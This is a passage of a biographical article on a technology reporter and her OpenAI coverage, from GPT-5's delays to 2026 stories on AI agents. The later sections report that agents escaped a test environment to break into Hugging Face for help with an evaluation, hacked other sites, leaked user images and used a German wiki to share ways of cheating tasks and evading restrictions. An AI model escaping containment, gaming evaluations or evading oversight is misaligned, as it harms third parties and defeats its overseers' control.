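Seetharaman's best-known technical story from these years, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (December 20, 2024), is about GPT-5, code-named Orion, which OpenAI could not get to work well enough. She reported that the model had been in development for more than 18 months. Microsoft had expected to see it around the middle of 2024. She had the sole byline and relied on people close to the project.

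OpenAI had made its earlier advances mainly through pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing. Bigger models trained on more data had reliably performed better. For Orion, OpenAI did at least two large training runs, and each took months and fell short of what the researchers had hoped for.

The first run, in mid-2023, also tested a new design. It went so slowly that a full-sized run would have taken extremely long and cost too much. The researchers adjusted the design and decided they needed more varied, higher-quality data than the public internet could provide. OpenAI hired people to write new material and also used AI-generated text.

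In early 2024 OpenAI tried some smaller training runs to build confidence, and in May it started another large one that it expected to last until November. After it began, researchers discovered that the data were less varied than they had thought, a problem the smaller runs had not shown. OpenAI had already spent too much to start again, so the researchers looked for other data to add while the training continued. Seetharaman could not establish whether this had worked.

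She wrote that a six-month run of this size typically costs around half a billion dollars in computing, based on public and private estimates rather than OpenAI's accounts. Epoch AI, a research group, puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development at $5 billion, so one such run would have used about a tenth of it. Seetharaman's sources said Orion was at best an improvement on OpenAI's existing models, but not a big enough one to justify the cost of keeping it running.

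She opened the story more gloomily, writing that it was unclear "when — or if" the project would work and that there might not be enough data in the world to make the model smart enough, according to the text quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*. Three days later she explained the delay on another Wall Street Journal podcast, *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Is Behind Schedule. What Happened?* (2024). Her report was one of several that winter that set off a debate about whether larger models had stopped getting much better. Altman publicly denied that progress had stalled, as Fortune (2025) noted.

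Orion's later history supported her account. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and two former employees told Fortune (2025) that it was originally supposed to be GPT-5. OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. Because the model was so expensive to run, the company had not decided whether to keep offering it to outside developers in the long term. Altman said it would be the last model the company built by the old method alone, according to Fortune (2025).

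The larger fear has not held up, and Seetharaman's story is now best read as a history of one failed attempt. The story had described an alternative that OpenAI was already pursuing, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. OpenAI combined that approach with its GPT models and launched GPT-5 in August 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, according to Fortune (2025). GPT-5.2 followed in December, according to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025). OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 series.

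### Other reporting on OpenAI

In July 2023 Seetharaman and Karen Hao wrote about workers in Kenya who had helped make ChatGPT less offensive. The workers read and labelled passages about violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such text. Some told the reporters that the job had traumatised them.

In August 2024 she and Matt Barnum reported that OpenAI had a tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT but had not released it. The tool relied on a watermark, a pattern in word choice that readers would not notice but software could find. According to internal documents, it was 99.9 percent effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. In an OpenAI survey of loyal users, nearly a third said the technology would put them off. The company told the Journal that it worried about the effect on some groups, such as non-native English speakers, and was looking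 into alternatives.

Roush's notice of her departure mentions no award for her reporting on OpenAI, only the two for the Facebook Files.

### Her reporting method

In the PEN America interview, Seetharaman said she takes what she hears from one source to a second, and then to a third. She talks to "as many people as possible" because she thinks her own opinions will never be as well informed as those of people who have worked inside the companies or dealt with their executives.

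Getting sources to talk is difficult. Many people in Silicon Valley have never spoken to a journalist, Seetharaman said, and what they know about reporters comes from staff training that warns them against leaking. Sources often ask whether she is secretly recording them. She tells them that this would be illegal in California, where both sides have to consent, and thinks it helps her credibility when they look up the law and find she was right.

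Keeping sources anonymous builds trust with them, but readers can't tell how many there were or whether they all heard the same thing from one colleague. Outsiders could check the GPT-5 story fairly soon because OpenAI released the model, but they couldn't easily check how many hours the GPT-4o testers had worked.

She also looks at how executives' personalities affect their products. She told PEN America that technology companies are "personality-driven" and that when the heads of two teams don't get along, it affects what they build. One of her examples was Mark Zuckerberg's decision to drop Facebook's fact-checkers. She pointed out that the company removed a transgender-themed design from its Messenger app around the same time. The 2023 profile of Altman fits this approach well. The approach is less helpful for GPT-5, where staff turmoil made things harder but the main obstacles were data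 and cost.

### Her views on the risks of AI

In the interview, Seetharaman mostly described what other people feared. She said people talked a lot about existential risk in the first year after ChatGPT came out, and that the discussion moved to elections and the political system in 2024. She called many of the people who worry about existential risk "incredibly sincere in their beliefs", and said others think nearer problems such as bias deserve more attention. She did not say which group she agreed with. By calling many of the first group sincere, she rejected the suspicion that warnings about extinction are only a sales pitch, but this suggests little about how likely she thinks the danger is.

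Seetharaman said the "broad conclusion" about the 2024 American election was that no single piece of fake news had warped what voters believed. She thought the existence of AI had sped up a wider loss of trust in institutions, particularly the media. She had seen this in her family, some of whom look at a picture or a story, assume AI probably made it, and give up trying to find out.

Seetharaman said she personally worries about the danger to local news. So-called pink slime sites look like local newspapers but are full of AI-generated material. Busy readers in places with little real reporting may skim the headlines and come away with a false idea of their town. Some areas have only one reporter, she said, and if that person gets the flu, it changes what the public hears about. Her sources on misinformation share her worry. She did not rule out AI as part of the solution, and wondered what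 it would take to build a system that could cover a city council meeting.

Seetharaman's firmest opinion was that AI is "not magic". She described it as the product of many small decisions, each traceable to a person with biases and interests, including any decision to let the system decide. She called these choices political and said people can change them.

This is convincing as an argument about responsibility, and it explains why so much of her reporting is about who at OpenAI decided what. But the people responsible may still be unable to predict or control the result, as Seetharaman allowed when she said that the decisions combine "sometimes in unexpected ways". In her own story about GPT-5, for example, OpenAI's researchers chose the training data themselves but did not see what was wrong with it until the expensive training run had begun.

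## Return to Reuters and reporting since 2025

On April 30, 2025, Roush reported that Seetharaman was leaving the Journal after a decade, without naming her next employer. By November she was back at Reuters, still covering AI and OpenAI. The Wisconsin School of Business (2025), part of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called her a Reuters tech correspondent in an account of her recent week on campus.

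### Wisconsin residency and press briefing

Seetharaman visited Wisconsin's business school as its 2025 Business Journalist in Residence. The school founded the program in 1989, and earlier visitors came from NPR, Forbes, The Washington Post and the Journal.

She led a public panel called "AI: Beyond the Headlines", where faculty members discussed how businesses and teachers were using AI and what its long-term effects might be. The panelists included Matt Seitz, who directs the school's AI Hub for Business. She also moderated an event on how academics can present their research to reporters.

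For the rest of the week she visited classes, met the school's new AI student organization and talked to business professors one-on-one about their research. She also visited the university's journalism school, its school of public affairs and a new humanities center that studies AI and uncertainty.

In January 2026 she briefed other journalists on AI and intellectual property. The National Press Foundation lists the briefing as "When AI and IP Collide: What Journalists Need to Know".

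### Her byline in other outlets

Her stories again appear on sites she has never worked for, as they did in her first years at Reuters. Insurance Journal lists five of them, three from 2012 to 2014 and two from August 2026, with none from her time at The Wall Street Journal.

Outlets credit agency stories differently. Euronext, a company that runs stock exchanges, carries Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* with both reporters' names, while the Canadian news channel CP24 credited the same Reuters story to "Reuters Staff". Three weeks later, the Malaysian newspaper The Star named all three writers of another Reuters exclusive, Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz's *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026). The Italian magazine Internazionale also published that story and offered readers a machine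 translation. A story's dateline is a better guide to Seetharaman's employer than the website that carries it, because the dateline gives the city, the date and the word "Reuters" in brackets.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Her main stories of 2026 are about AI agents, systems that complete tasks by taking actions on their own, such as running code or using websites. In July some of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets.

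Hugging Face announced in mid-July that it had detected an intrusion and suspected an AI agent acting on its own, but did not yet know whose agent it was. On July 21, OpenAI said that two of its most capable models were responsible, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI had been testing them with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models had broken into Hugging Face to look for help with a test. In a blog post quoted by the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI said they had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

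Reuters then reported that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed, according to the summary by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, published on July 25. Seetharaman and Satter later wrote that the break-in "went undetected for more than a week". The delay is a separate failure from the escape. OpenAI could defend reduced safeguards during a test by pointing to the isolated environment, but that defense is weak if nobody notices for a week that the models have left it.

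Seetharaman wrote the two August stories in Insurance Journal with Raphael Satter, a Reuters reporter in Washington. On August 3 they reported that OpenAI had found other cases of agents escaping containment as it widened its investigation. On August 27 they covered a report in which OpenAI said agents had broken into its own systems during internal tests.

OpenAI had also asked two researchers from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face breach, but it set the terms. According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), their review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that week. The researchers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said those terms made a truly independent investigation impossible.

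### The German wiki

On September 4 Seetharaman and Satter reported an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Starting in May, its agents had used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. They shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions.

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader who became an AI researcher, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents while searching the internet for unauthorized activity. They gave their report to Reuters before publishing it.

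The researchers' evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose a username. Much of the activity in the server logs came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, though so do many other companies. The researchers also saw OpenAI employees visit the site repeatedly after the episode. Nolan adds that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people with ties to OpenAI visited the site, which is harder to explain as a coincidence.

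Reuters added that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Seetharaman and Satter. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more closely at this kind of activity but met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers.

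OpenAI told the reporters that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, and that both Reuters and the researchers had refused to share. This was a fair complaint about the technical findings, but OpenAI didn't need the report to say whether its officials already knew about the wiki. The company denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. It also said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach.

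OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident after the story came out. In a statement on X, it called the incident misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and compared it with cases it had already disclosed. It argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. It did not say when it had found out, according to Nolan, so it neither confirmed nor specifically denied the Reuters sources' most damaging claim.

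Nolan's article also says that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. The story on Euronext's site calls the sources "people familiar with the matter", who may or may not be employees, and describes resistance to a wider investigation, not orders to stay silent.

Seetharaman and Satter's wording was loose in places. They wrote that OpenAI's new Astra model "could evade human monitoring", but OpenAI's tests had found only that Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's did. They also wrote that the agents in the Hugging Face case "autonomously plotted a digital heist", a more dramatic picture of AI than the one Seetharaman gave PEN America, where she traced these systems back to decisions by people. Most of the new information in the story, though, is about how people responded to what they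 learned.

### Reactions to the wiki story

The date OpenAI learned of the incident could matter legally in Europe. On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies with the riskiest general-purpose models have 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. If the wiki episode counted as serious and OpenAI had known about it for weeks, a report filed only after the Reuters story could have been late. Benton (2026) reports in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* that members of the European Parliament asked the EU's AI Office to "use its new powers" instead of relying on companies to report themselves.

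The United States had no law requiring OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to the company after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. After the wiki story, Ryan said OpenAI had refused to answer. On September 16 the company published a voluntary framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean toward openness "even when significance is uncertain."

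### Leaked images and a longer list of incidents

Nine days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted online 53 images from ChatGPT users. Seetharaman covered the disclosure with Satter and Jeff Horwitz, who had worked with her on the Facebook stories, in the exclusive that Internazionale and The Star reprinted. The story draws on OpenAI's announcements, unnamed people, and outsiders who had found incidents on their own.

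| What the story reported | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users | OpenAI |
| OpenAI notified dozens of third parties about improper activity | OpenAI |
| OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September, and the number was still rising | One unnamed person for the estimate, two for the rise |
| Roughly 100 people had some part in the work to understand the Hugging Face hack | Three unnamed people |
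| Company lawyers shaped an unusually closed investigation | Two unnamed people |
| Agents tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website | Transluce, an AI research nonprofit |
| Agents broke into an Australian government health data portal in June | Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister |

The agents had access to the images because OpenAI trains models on some of its customers' data. It excludes data from business customers, but ordinary ChatGPT users have to opt out. OpenAI said it first removes names, contact information and metadata, which should make the material hard to trace to anyone. Three people familiar with its practices told Seetharaman and colleagues that the process might miss some personal information, which could then leak while a model was working.

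OpenAI would not say whether the 53 images showed real people or were AI-generated, or when the agents had posted them. That makes it hard to judge how serious the leak was, since leaking family photographs would matter much more than leaking generated pictures. The company said most of the images were already offline and it was asking hosting providers to remove the rest.

The reporters also counted more than 15 incidents of varying severity that OpenAI, outside researchers or Albanese had made public in two months. The difference between this count and the two dozen in the table doesn't show how many incidents OpenAI was hiding. The two dozen is one person's estimate of what the company had found by mid-September, while the reporters' count includes cases that outsiders found and disclosures made after that date. The headline of Mills (2026), *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose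 dozens of third party incidents*, refers to dozens of incidents, but Reuters reported that OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, and a single incident can affect several of them.

Albanese gave the most precise timeline. He said OpenAI discovered the Australian break-in in August but told his government only on September 10, in an email to a general inbox. He had told Sam Altman directly that this was unacceptable. Albanese spoke on the record, unlike the sources who described OpenAI's internal investigation, and his government had received the email.

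The September 25 story described the dispute about the lawyers in stronger terms. On September 4, Reuters had written that efforts to widen the investigation met resistance from people including legal advisers. It now wrote that lawyers had discouraged investigators from including other incidents. OpenAI also broadened its denial. The company had first denied that its lawyers discouraged investigation of "the incident", which left open whether they had objected to a wider inquiry. It now said they had not discouraged deeper investigation at all. The two accounts could both be honest descriptions of the same meeting if a lawyer advised finishing the Hugging Face report first and an investigator took that as an instruction to stop looking.

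OpenAI said its review would take months because it had so many records to search. Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported similar behavior by their own agents after the Hugging Face breach prompted them to check.
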